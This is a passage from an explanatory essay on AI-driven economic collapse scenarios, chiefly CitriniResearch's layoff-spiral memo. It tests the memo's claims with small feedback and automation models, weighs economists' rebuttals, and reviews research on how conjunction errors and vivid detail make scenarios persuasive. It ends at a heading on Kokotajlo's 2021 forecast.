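CitriniResearch calls this "a feedback loop with no natural brake". In an ordinary recession, too much building leads to a slump in construction, interest rates fall, and builders start again. In the memo's scenario, the slump is caused by AI, which keeps getting better and cheaper. Companies keep buying AI even when demand is weak, because it replaces more expensive labor. In one example, a company that spent $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI.

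That example doesn't quite fit the rest of the argument. Elsewhere in the memo, companies put every dollar they save on staff into AI, but this company saves $30 million on wages and puts only $15 million of it into AI. The other $15 million must have gone to shareholders, lenders or customers. The $15 million spent on AI also became income for people at chipmakers, power companies and building firms. Whether anything slows the loop depends largely on what all these people do with the money.

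### When the loop runs away

A small model makes the claim easier to test. Suppose that workers cut their spending by *c* for each dollar of income they lose. Transfers, such as unemployment benefits, replace a share *t* of lost wages, so the actual cut in spending is *c*(1 − *t*). Firms respond to each dollar of lost sales by cutting wages by *r*. One dollar of lost wages therefore leads to a further loss of *g* = *c*(1 − *t*)*r*, which leads to another of *g*², and so on. If *g* is below 1, total lost wages per dollar of initial loss are

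1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1 / (1 − *c*(1 − *t*)*r*)

If *g* is 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the one before, and the total has no limit.

| Spending cut *c* | Share replaced *t* | Wage cut *r* | *g* | Total lost wages per initial $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.40 | $1.67 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.20 | No limit |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.84 | $6.25 |

With the values in the top row, a lost dollar causes a further loss of 40 cents, then 16 cents, then about 6, and the slump fades. In the middle row, the further losses grow from $1.20 to $1.44, and the tenth is more than $6. The bottom row is the same as the middle row except that transfers replace 30% of lost wages, and the slump is still severe but ends.

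CitriniResearch never states any of these values. A writer could tell the same story of layoffs, weaker spending and more layoffs about all three rows, but the claim that the loop has no brake would be true only in the middle row. Near the threshold, small differences in *g* also change the total a great deal, from $6.25 at *g* = 0.84 to $10 at 0.90 and $20 at 0.95.

The memo's claim holds only if *r* is high. A firm that cut wages in proportion to its sales would have an *r* well below 1, because wages take up only part of its revenue. For *r* to exceed 1, firms must cut more than a dollar of wages for each dollar of sales they lose. The memo argues that they might, because a company under pressure replaces people it would otherwise have kept. But it can do this only while it still has staff whom AI can replace. So even in the middle row the losses would eventually stop, though perhaps only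 after most office workers had lost their jobs.

A new job works much like a transfer in this model. The former product manager replaces a quarter of her old income by driving. If everyone replaced the same share, *t* would be 0.25, and with *c* = 0.8 and *r* = 1.5, *g* would fall to 0.9. This slightly overstates the effect, because her driving also lowers other drivers' pay. At these values of *c* and *r*, any replacement share above one-sixth would stop the explosion.

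The formula also leaves out everyone except workers. When *r* is 1.5, a firm that loses a dollar of sales saves $1.50 in wages, leaving 50 cents more for its owners or AI suppliers. Suppose they spend a share *p* of this money on consumption or on new buildings and equipment. Without transfers, each dollar of lost sales then leads to a further loss of 1.20 − 0.50*p* dollars instead of 1.20, and the loop no longer explodes if *p* is above 0.4. If they spent 80 cents of every extra dollar, as workers do, the loop would not explode however high *r* was.

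In the memo, the largest cloud companies are still spending $150–200 billion a quarter on data centres during the slump, so *p* is not zero. They might stop if too few customers were left to justify the investment, but then the argument would depend on a collapse in investment, which contradicts the memo.

### Why firms that see the harm coming may still cause it

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) take up the memo's phrase about a missing brake and ask why companies would not restrain themselves. If every firm can see that layoffs will cost it customers, each has a reason to hold back. The paper argues that this reason is too weak, because most of the customers lost through one firm's layoffs are other firms' customers.

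In their model, *N* identical firms sell to the same customers, who include their workers. Each firm chooses what share of its jobs to automate. Automating a job saves *s*, the wage minus the cost of the AI. It also costs the industry *ℓ* in sales, because the displaced worker has less to spend. The firms share sales equally, so the one that automated the job loses only *ℓ*/*N*. The easiest jobs come first, and the cost of fitting AI into the firm's work rises steadily, reaching *k* for the last job. The firm stops when the next job is no longer worth automating:

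share automated when each firm decides alone = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) / *k*

share that maximises the firms' combined profit = (*s* − *ℓ*) / *k*

In the paper's illustrative example, a job pays $100 and AI can do it for $30, so the firm saves $70 by automating it. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost income elsewhere and spends half of any income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If there are seven firms, $5 of this loss falls on the firm that automated the job and $30 on its rivals. With *k* at $100, each firm automates 65% of its jobs. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the whole $35 loss and automate only 35%.

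Foresight doesn't help, because 65% is the best choice for each firm whatever the others do. When they all choose it, their profit rises by about $1.60 per original job, compared with about $6.10 if they had all stopped at 35%. Workers' income falls by 45.5% instead of 24.5%.

More competition makes the problem worse because each firm then bears a smaller part of the loss, while a monopolist would bear all of it and choose the efficient level of automation. In CitriniResearch's memo, AI helps dozens of new delivery firms enter the market, which in this model would increase excessive automation. Better AI would also increase it, because a firm whose AI produces more than its workers did hopes to win customers from its rivals, but no firm gains market share when all of them do the same.

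In this example, though, the firms still earn a little more than if none of them had automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also describe a harsher case in which AI costs nothing to integrate, every firm automates everything, and all of them end up poorer. This happens only if the saving *s* is smaller than the lost sales *ℓ*. With the values above, AI would have to cost more than $65 for each $100 job. The harsher case therefore applies to fairly expensive AI, not the nearly free AI in the memo. If AI were very cheap and easy to integrate, firms that cared only about profit would choose full automation even if they decided together.

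The model also does not contain a spiral. It has a single round of decisions, and in its basic version a job produces the same output whether a person or an AI does it. Firms keep selling the same quantity at lower prices, so real output never falls. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect that several industries together would harm one another and make the problem larger, but they have not modelled this. They show one step in the memo's argument, that sensible decisions by each firm can add up to a bad result for all of them, but they do not show that the losses would keep growing.

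That step is fairly robust. How much owners spend matters much less here than in the small model of the spiral. If owners spent half their profits on the industry's products, each firm would automate about 61% of its jobs instead of 65%. Falling wages would also slow automation by making workers cheaper, but they would close the gap completely only if pay fell close to the cost of AI.

### Why they prefer a tax to a basic income

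A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount. In the model, it raises every firm's sales by an amount that doesn't depend on how many jobs the firm automates, so each firm still chooses to automate 65%. People are better off, but firms still have the same reason to automate too much. If the higher sales attract new firms into the industry, that reason gets slightly stronger. A tax on profits also fails, because a firm that keeps 80% of its profits still wants them to be as large as possible.

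A tax of $30 on each automated job would work, because it charges the firm for the sales that its rivals lose. The tax cuts the saving from $70 to $40, the firm's own lost sales reduce it to $35, and the firm stops after automating 35% of its jobs. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed charging people for the harm they cause to others. A voluntary agreement would do less. If four of the seven firms agreed to act together, they would automate 50% of their jobs while the other three stayed at 65%, and each member would gain by quietly leaving the agreement.

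The tax has practical difficulties. A tax office would have to work out how many jobs each firm had automated, which is hard when a firm never hires the people it would otherwise have needed. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think payroll and purchasing records would be good enough. They concede that a tax in one country could push automation abroad.

The paper's abstract overstates the conclusion by claiming that only an automation tax can correct the problem. In the model, payments made specifically to displaced workers also change firms' incentives, because they reduce the sales lost with each job. If these payments replaced all of the lost income, *ℓ* would be zero and the problem would disappear. The paper acknowledges this later, but raises the concern that generous payments would discourage people from retraining. Its argument against basic income applies only to paying everyone the same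 amount.

### A different question about redistribution

Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, stays closer to the memo and borrows its term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but doesn't reach workers' pay. Chen calls the paper a stress test, not a forecast. In the paper, labour's share of national income falls as AI replaces workers, and falls faster when disappointing sales push firms to automate more. It rises again when the economy creates new tasks that need people. Depending on which force is strongest, the share can hold steady or rise, settle at a lower level, or collapse.

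This is an improvement on the memo, which describes only the collapse. Chen also states a threshold, in Proposition 1: a rate of improvement in AI above which the decline runs away. The printed proof doesn't support it. The usual way to find such a threshold is to disturb the labour share slightly and ask whether the disturbance shrinks or grows. It shrinks if a number called the eigenvalue is negative. Chen gives this number as

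*λ* = −(*d*·*f*′ − *ρ*′ + *βc̄*)

Here *d*·*f*′ represents the replacement of workers by AI, *ρ*′ the creation of new tasks, and *βc̄* the feedback from weak demand. Chen concludes that the economy is stable as long as *d*·*f*′ is not too large. But a larger *d*·*f*′ makes *λ* more negative, so according to the formula, faster replacement would make the economy more stable.

The feedback from demand also has the wrong sign. A lower labour share reduces spending, which makes firms automate more and lowers the share again, so this term should make the economy less stable. Chen says that setting *λ* to zero produces the threshold, but doing so gives *d*·*f*′ = *ρ*′ − *βc̄*, which differs from the equation in the proposition. The full derivation is in an online appendix, so the mistake may be only in the summary. As printed, the proposition lists sensible possibilities but doesn't give a reliable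 boundary between them.

Chen's result on redistribution doesn't depend on that proof. In the model, spending per dollar of output is

*c̄s* + (1 − *c̄*)(1 − *s*) + *τ*

where *s* is now labour's share of income, *c̄* is the fraction of labour income that people spend, and *τ* is government transfers. Chen assumes that owners spend the fraction 1 − *c̄*. If *c̄* is 0.8 and labour's share drops from 60% to 50%, spending without transfers falls from 56 cents per dollar of output to 50. Transfers of 6 cents would fill the hole. This is somewhat optimistic, because it treats transfers as pure extra spending. If the government raised the money by taxing owners, they would spend less, and it would need to move 10 cents, the whole of what workers had lost. Either way, redistribution can make up for the lost demand.

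This doesn't contradict Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas. Chen asks whether people will have enough money to buy what the economy produces, whereas they ask whether firms will automate more than is good for them collectively. A generous basic income could keep people spending without stopping firms from automating 65% of jobs when 35% would be better. An automation tax could cut that to 35% but still leave the people who lost their jobs with very little to live on, unless the government spent the revenue on them.

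Chen also looked for early signs of the mechanism in US wage data for 22 groups of occupations. Between 2019 and 2023, pay grew more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI. The same was true between 2015 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, so most of the pattern must have another cause. Subtracting the earlier trend leaves a slowdown small enough to be chance (*p* = 0.14).

### The economists' objections

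*2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a rebuttal by Frank Flight, a strategist at the trading firm Citadel Securities, appeared two days after the memo. Its broadest objection is based on national accounting. Everything an economy produces counts as consumption, investment, government spending or net exports, so if output rises, at least one of these must rise too. Flight therefore argues that AI cannot make output surge while total demand collapses.

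The identity is true by definition, but it weakens the memo less than Flight suggests. In CitriniResearch's scenario, output grows at first, while companies invest heavily in AI, and then real GDP shrinks for two quarters in a row. Neither stage violates the identity. Flight's argument is more useful for calculating how much investment the growing stage would need. Consumption is about 70% of US output in the memo, so a 5% fall in consumption would reduce GDP by 3.5%. Citadel Securities put spending on AI infrastructure at about 2% of GDP in early 2026. That spending would have to rise to 5.5% to fill the gap, or more if much of the money were spent on imported chips.

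*Economists Challenge Citrini's AI Doom Thesis, Call It 'Allegorical'* (Cingari, 2026) reports a related point from Gerard MacDonell of Front Harbor Macro Research. He argued that production generates income, that whoever receives this income is likely to spend it, and that the Federal Reserve could cut interest rates if demand did weaken. In the small model, the claim about spending means that *p* is high. The memo's answer on interest rates is that cheap credit can't make human work scarce again. That is true, but a rate cut can encourage other people to spend and invest without restoring the old jobs.

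Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, focuses on prices. If AI makes services cheaper, people who keep their jobs can buy more with the same pay, and their extra spending can offset the spending cuts of those who lose their jobs. He points out that streaming wiped out video rental stores within a few years without causing a recession, and that the technology boom of the 1990s led to one only when it ended. Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, likewise focuses on prices. He objects that CitriniResearch follows the workers who lose their income but never asks what happens to demand when intelligence becomes much cheaper. He accepts that economies sometimes spiral downwards, but argues that shocks usually set off forces that dampen them, and that a writer who assumes those forces will be overcome has to explain how.

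Krugman allows one exception. If the losers were deep in debt, they might have to cut their spending by more than the winners raised theirs. He sees no evidence of this, but the memo develops this part of the story in the most detail. Chen calculates how sharply default risk could rise as income falls, using an assumed formula rather than the records of real borrowers. A borrower whose income is 1.5 times the required debt payments starts with about a 2% chance of default. The chance rises to 18% if income falls by 20%, and to 40% if it falls by 30%. Chen also says that a mortgage crisis would require income losses that last, hit many similar borrowers together, and come when lenders couldn't or wouldn't renegotiate.

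Flight's best argument against "no natural brake" is about the price of computing power. Replacing most office work would take far more computing than companies used in early 2026. If they all tried to buy it at once, its price would rise, and AI would cost more than a person for some tasks. Firms would then stop replacing people in those tasks. CitriniResearch assumes that AI keeps getting cheaper throughout, which could happen if chips and software improve faster than demand grows. If demand grows faster instead, the rising price of computing would act as a natural brake on the loop.

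Citadel Securities also cited data from early 2026. Unemployment was 4.28%, job postings for software engineers were 11% higher than a year before, and the share of people using AI at work every day looked stable. New business applications were rising, and data centres were creating construction jobs. These figures were good evidence that the spiral had not begun by February 2026, but they are little evidence about whether it could begin later. CitriniResearch itself wrote at the end of the memo that the feedback loops had not started.

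Flight ended with a list of conditions for a lasting slump, including almost total replacement of workers and no response from the government. These conditions are stricter than necessary. In the small model, with *c* at 0.8 and *r* at 1.5, the loop still explodes if transfers replace 10% of lost wages. Even a loop that stops can multiply the initial loss several times. Noah Smith made a more modest claim about policy in his Noahpinion post *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*. He thinks AI probably won't crash the economy, and that if it does, governments know how to deal with it. In the memo, governments know roughly what to do but take too long to agree on it, which is a political prediction that economic theory can't settle.

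The memo has some historical support. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, describes the "Engels' pause", a period in the late 18th and early 19th centuries when British output per person grew while wages stagnated. The episode shows that workers can wait a long time for their share of a new technology's benefits. But the British economy grew throughout, so stagnant wages need not cause demand to collapse.

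*James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario*, a summary of a podcast interview, reports that the founder of CitriniResearch meant the memo as a scenario with a 10–15% probability. That estimate is the nearest thing to a reply from the memo's side, but it doesn't answer the objections. If owners' spending or the price of computing would stop the loop, 10–15% is too high, and if nothing would stop it, the probability depends mainly on how fast companies adopt AI. It also isn't clear how much of the story would have to happen for the estimate to count as right.

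### Learning from an invented economy

Economists often reason from invented worlds. Robert Sugden, an economist at the University of East Anglia, examined this practice in *Credible Worlds* (2000). One of his main examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin that had too few neighbours of its own kind. Even when the rule required only a little over a third of a coin's neighbours to match it, the coins soon separated into blocks.

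Schelling built his segregation model without measuring any real city. Sugden argued that readers learn from the model by induction, much as they might study a few real cities and draw conclusions about another. They see mild preferences produce sharp segregation in an imaginary city and infer that the same cause may be at work in real ones. Their confidence should depend on whether the imaginary city is credible, meaning that it could be real given what they know about the world. Sugden compared the model to a realistic novel, whose characters never existed but behave as people might. He also thought the model's assumptions should fit together naturally and not look chosen to produce a particular result.

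Parts of the memo do well by this standard. Software companies do charge by the user, and some insurers do profit from customers who never compare prices. A reader can reasonably infer that AI agents could hurt such businesses, and that the damage could spread to their lenders. The economy-wide spiral is less credible because the assumptions behind it fit together less well. Half of the example company's savings are never accounted for, and customers save money on commissions and card fees but never seem to spend it.

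Readers of Schelling's model can also change the rule, move the coins again and find out when segregation stops. The memo gives them only a single sequence of events with a fixed outcome. They can still take from it a conditional claim worth modelling, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas did. Their model shows that part of the claim holds under assumptions that anyone can inspect and change. Neither equations nor a story can establish whether those assumptions are true of the American economy.

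It is especially hard to show in a story that nothing would slow a feedback loop, because the writer can leave out a force that would slow it simply by not mentioning it. CitriniResearch's claim of "no natural brake" covers everything that might slow the loop, including forces that nobody there thought of. To test it, economists would have to measure how much firms cut wages when they lose sales because of AI layoffs, and how much of the extra profit its recipients spend.

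## Why can a detailed story persuade more than its probability warrants?

A writer can make a scenario more convincing by leaving out whatever would prevent it or by adding detail. Each new detail tends to make the story easier to believe, but it can't make the story more likely and nearly always makes it less likely.

This follows from the conjunction rule: the probability that two things both happen is never higher than the probability that one of them happens. Every future with both mass layoffs and a mortgage crisis is also a future with a mortgage crisis. For a story with *n* steps, the probability of the whole is

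*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

where each *p* is the chance of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, every step looks like a good bet, but the whole story is only 11% likely. At 90% a step, it is 35% likely. Each step would need a chance of more than 93% to make the story likelier than not. The founder of CitriniResearch gave the memo's scenario a 10–15% probability, which is about what ten steps at 80% would produce.

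Critics can also misuse this calculation by ignoring how earlier events change the probability of later ones. Suppose mass layoffs have a 20% chance, and a large fall in consumer spending has a 10% chance without mass layoffs but a 70% chance after them. The chance of both is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14%. Someone who multiplied 20% by 10% would get 2% and dismiss the story too quickly.

### An invasion of Poland

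The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested whether professional forecasters respect the conjunction rule (*Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). Their subjects were 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most worked as analysts, and many had used scenarios in their jobs.

One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A separate group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. Everyone chose from nine probabilities, from "less than .01%" to "50% or more". The second group should have given lower estimates, because relations could also break down without an invasion, but its average was more than three times the first group's.

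Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern with two other events, one of which they asked students about. The averages are geometric means, which suit estimates that differ by factors of ten or more.

| Outcome in 1983 | Who estimated | Outcome alone | Added cause | Outcome with cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland | 0.47% |
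| US oil consumption drops 30% | Forecasters | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.36% |
| Flood drowns over 1,000 people in North America | Students | 2.2% | Earthquake in California | 3.1% |

Each person in these experiments saw only one version of a question, so nobody contradicted themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer, points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that this design rules out one misreading. The first group can't have taken its question to mean "a break in relations but no invasion", because it never heard about an invasion.

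The two groups' averages are inconsistent, but the experiment can't show which one is wrong. Some forecasters in the first group may have overlooked Poland and put the risk too low, in which case the second group could have been closer to the truth. So a story may sometimes correct an oversight. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities, which they said could be "highly misleading".

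In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether it was more probable that a randomly chosen man had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second can't be more probable, but 58% chose it. They then changed the second statement so that one man had had the heart attack and an unrelated man was over 55. Only 29% made the error. The extra detail was much more persuasive when it seemed to explain the heart attack.

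Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. This rose to 50% when the finding added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. The motive could only lower the probability, because he might have killed the employee for some other reason.

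Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than to judge how likely both are together, and that the first estimate then raises the second. If so, scenarios are especially likely to produce this error, because almost every event in them is there to cause the next one. A reader of CitriniResearch's memo may correctly think that mass layoffs among well-paid homeowners would probably lead to mortgage defaults, and then overestimate the chance that both will happen.

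Detail can still make a forecast more useful. Tversky and Kahneman note that "inflation will be between 6% and 9%" may be a more valuable forecast than "between 3% and 12%", although the second is more likely to be right. A scenario with no details would be hard to refute, but readers would learn very little from it.

### Imagining an outcome and listing its parts

People may also raise their estimate of an event's probability after simply imagining it. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a successful college football team. Those who imagined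 a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's win–loss record did not differ.

Carroll also asked some of the students to explain the outcome they had imagined, but their answers were no different from those of students who had only imagined it. He concluded that people judge an event more likely when it comes to mind easily, a shortcut known as the availability heuristic. A scenario makes its outcome easy to picture, so it could make that outcome seem more likely even to readers who don't remember the argument.

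The effect depends on how easy the event is to imagine. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini, Schwartzman and Reynolds, 1985) lists several earlier studies that agree with Carroll's. In one, people who imagined being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. But in the paper's own experiment, trying to imagine a disease with vague, unfamiliar symptoms made people think they were less likely to catch it. Writers who describe a very strange future may therefore make it seem less likely than it is.

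Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler studied what happens when someone lists the parts of an event, in *Support Theory* (1994). "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" covers exactly the same deaths as "death from an accident", but people usually judge the longer description to be more probable. In this theory, people attach a weight, called support, to each description. Their judged probability of *A* as opposed to *B* is

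*s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

and the support for an event tends to grow when someone spells out its parts.

Suppose a reader gives "AI causes a recession by 2028" a support of 2, and "it doesn't" a support of 8. The judged probability of a recession is 2/10, or 20%. A writer then lists three ways AI could cause one: mass layoffs, failed loans to software firms and a collapse in AI investment. If the reader gives these a support of 1.5, 1 and 1, the total is 3.5, and the judged probability rises to 3.5/11.5, or 30%. If someone else then lists ways a recession might be avoided, and the support for "it doesn't" rises from 8 to 12, the judged probability falls to 23%. Unless something on the lists was new to them, the reader has changed their estimate twice without learning anything about the economy.

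### How well the findings have held up

The most famous conjunction problem is about Linda, a fictional woman whose description makes her sound like a feminist. Many people wrongly think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. In 2021, Chandrashekar and colleagues replicated a later version of this experiment with 1,032 people, in a preregistered study whose methods were fixed before data collection. They found the error with Linda but not with James, a second character. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*.

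How often people make the error depends heavily on the question. In *The illusion of replacement in research into the development of thinking biases*, Morsanyi, Chiesi and colleagues used problems in which neither half of the combined statement fitted the description. Far fewer people made the error on these problems than on the usual ones, but it was still fairly common among both adolescents and adults.

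The wording of a question also affects these judgments. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* describes the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that many such biases disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman's own results partly support him. When they asked what percentage of men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65% of students wrongly gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, 25% made this error, and only 11% did if they first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. Scenarios rarely prompt readers to count cases in this way.

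Support theory's formula, given above, is also only an approximation. It requires the judged probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that people's answers sometimes add up to more and sometimes to less. Other experiments from the 1970s and 1980s support the result of Carroll's election study, but there doesn't seem to be a large modern replication.

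People do make conjunction errors, but no fixed correction applies to every story. Tversky and Kahneman chose their problems to produce errors and said that the results don't show how common such errors are. The Poland result therefore doesn't justify dividing every scenario's apparent probability by three.

### Do AI scenarios change what readers believe?

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether reading *AI 2027*, CitriniResearch's memo or *Plan A* changes the probabilities readers assign to events, though several studies come close.

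Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning and randomly gave each one of four short readings. One was an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a dramatic near future. Another was a WIRED article that mentioned neither superhuman AI nor human extinction. Participants rated nine statements before and after reading, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the Aschenbrenner excerpt had much the same effect as the WIRED article. One participant complained about "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

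Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Experts who already have firm views are also probably the hardest readers to persuade.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) found that newcomers' estimates of the risk rose more than other people's. The researchers surveyed 89 people before and after an event at Harvard where Nate Soares argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, and Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him. The average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the topic raised theirs by 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. However, the audience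 had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and one of the researchers was the speaker. Soares also gave the audience arguments, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a story.

Larger studies have looked at concern instead of probability. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Tabi Ward and her colleagues gave 1,794 people a short story about a harm from AI. All the stories raised concern, but those about a single victim raised it more than those with statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story, about a nerve agent designed by AI, was the only one set in a hypothetical future. In three experiments with 10,800 people, reported by Neuroscience News in 2025, Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms.

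A near date seems to affect people less than a vivid description of a victim. In an experiment reported by UC Merced, Anil Menon and a colleague told different groups in March 2024 that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The people given 2026 were not significantly more alarmed than the others.

A person may reasonably worry more about a 5% risk after understanding how bad the outcome would be, without thinking it any more likely. Feeling that a future is close is also different from wanting a policy to change. *The As-If Machine* (2026) makes this distinction in two experiments in which participants worked with an AI system to write stories about their own lives under different policies on science funding and satellite security.

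*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports a very small experiment in which 42 members of a LessWrong chat group estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the US and China. About half first imagined being the American president during a crisis over a Chinese AI breakthrough, and their estimates tended to be higher than the others'. If the result held in a larger sample, it would mean that readers don't simply expect more of whatever a story shows them. A frightening story might convince them that someone will act to prevent the events it describes.

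Market reactions can't replace these experiments, because investors can sell a share without believing the story if they expect others to sell. *Nobody Knows Anything* (Thompson, 2026) compared the response to CitriniResearch's memo with the alarm over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, but investors didn't have to believe the memo to sell.

A better test would randomly assign people to read a full scenario, a plain list of its main claims or an unrelated article. Everyone would then estimate the probability of the scenario's outcome and of its particular sequence of events. If the full scenario raised estimates more than the list did, the extra effect would come from the storytelling, though some of it could reflect better understanding.

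### An unlikely story about a likely outcome

In a jasmi.news interview, Jasmine Sun asked Kokotajlo whether a long chain of predictions creates an illusion of certainty. He agreed that every added claim makes the story less likely (the conjunction rule), but he still expects events to broadly resemble *AI 2027*.

An outcome can be much more likely than any one story about how it happens. Suppose there are twenty routes to the same outcome, each with a 2% probability, and no two of them can both happen. The outcome is then 20 × 2% = 40% likely, but a story that describes any one route is 98% likely to be wrong. The probabilities add up like this only because the routes are mutually exclusive. If they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

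Tversky and Kahneman also argued that people who estimate probabilities by imagining scenarios tend to overrate outcomes that need a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, and underrate outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. A plan with ten steps, each 90% likely to work if the earlier ones did, has a 35% chance of success. The chance that it fails at a particular step ranges from 10% for the first to about 4% for the last. Any one story of failure is therefore much less likely than the story of success, but failure as a whole is 65% likely. This is a reason for caution about recommendation scenarios like *Plan A*, which show readers one detailed path to success.

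Kokotajlo's reply is persuasive only if we have some reason to believe that the other nineteen routes exist. The story describes only one, and describing it vividly is no evidence of how many others there are. If there were three routes at 2% each, the outcome would be 6% likely, and the scenario could read exactly the same.

Nobody can predict the order in which red and black will come up over 10,000 spins of a European roulette wheel, and any particular order is almost impossible. But if players bet the same amount on red every time, the casino has a better than 99% chance of ending up ahead. People can be confident of this because they know the odds of each spin, and an account of one evening at the table would not make them more confident.

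A reason to believe an AI scenario could come from a general argument that covers many cases, past episodes with similar causes, or a model in which the outcome still occurs after large changes to the assumptions. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model gives some support of this kind for excessive automation, which occurs in it under a range of costs and numbers of competitors, but gives none for CitriniResearch's spiral. Forecasts by people who worked separately could also help, but forecasts by ten writers who had all read *AI 2027* would not be independent.

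Counting routes isn't enough either, because they may share a step. Suppose all twenty routes need AI agents that can do most office work. If such agents have an 80% chance of arriving in time, and the outcome has a 50% chance if they do, the outcome's overall chance is 40%, as before. If new evidence cuts the chance of such agents to 20%, the outcome's chance falls to 10%, however many routes there are. In *AI 2027*, much depends on AI systems speeding up AI research, so a critic who doubts that step is challenging most of the similar futures as well as the one in the story.

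### Reading more than one scenario

Kokotajlo would counter the illusion of certainty with a branching tree of scenarios. At the time of the interview, his team was working on two more branches for *AI 2027*. The team also ran a contest for other people's scenarios, but he said it drew only about 15 entries, mostly of very low quality.

Support theory gives some grounds for countering one detailed story with another. People lower their estimate of an outcome's probability when someone spells out the alternatives, so a reader of CitriniResearch's memo should become less certain of the outcome it describes after reading an equally detailed story in which cheaper services leave households with more to spend.

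But each new story may also make its own outcome seem likelier. A reader who judged four contrasting scenarios separately might give each 40%, for a total of 160%. Asking the reader to divide 100% among the four scenarios and "none of these" would prevent this, but readers will probably still give "none of these" too little, because nobody has spelled out what it contains. A future in which companies adopt AI agents slowly and unemployment barely changes would be hard to turn into a memorable story, though it might be quite likely.

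Contrasting scenarios can correct only the assumptions on which they differ. The two endings of *AI 2027* share the same events up to the point where they split, so comparing them may help a reader think about what to do at that point, but not judge whether the world will get there.

The choice of scenarios can also bias readers' estimates. People with little else to go on tend to spread probability evenly over the options they see, which psychologists call partition dependence. If a report contains four disasters and one good outcome, a reader who gives each 20% will conclude that disaster is 80% likely. If the writer had combined the disasters into one scenario and divided the good outcome into four, the same reader would have concluded that disaster was 20% likely. Readers are prone to this mistake when writers choose policy scenarios for their relevance.

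Tversky and Kahneman's heart attack questions suggest another precaution, which works even with a single scenario. Readers of the memo could imagine 100 possible versions of June 2028 and estimate how many have US unemployment above 10%. They could then estimate how many of those versions have AI layoffs as the main cause, and how many of that second group also have a mortgage crisis that followed. Counting this way makes it harder to forget that each group is a subset of the one before.

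## How have dated scenarios compared with events?

Readers can now compare the earlier of Kokotajlo's two scenarios, *What 2026 looks like*, with five years of events. He posted it in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He expected events to diverge from it quickly, and wrote that the exercise had made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future".

In the story, companies turn language models into chatbots in 2022, and people enjoy them but don't rely on them for much. Hype becomes extreme in 2023 and fades in 2024. By 2025, developers care less about making models bigger and more about letting them work longer in "bureaucracies", his word for groups of models that call on one another and check each other's work. In 2026, AI assistants start doing serious paid work. Some workers lose their jobs, but world economic growth doesn't speed up.

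### Kokotajlo's record since 2021

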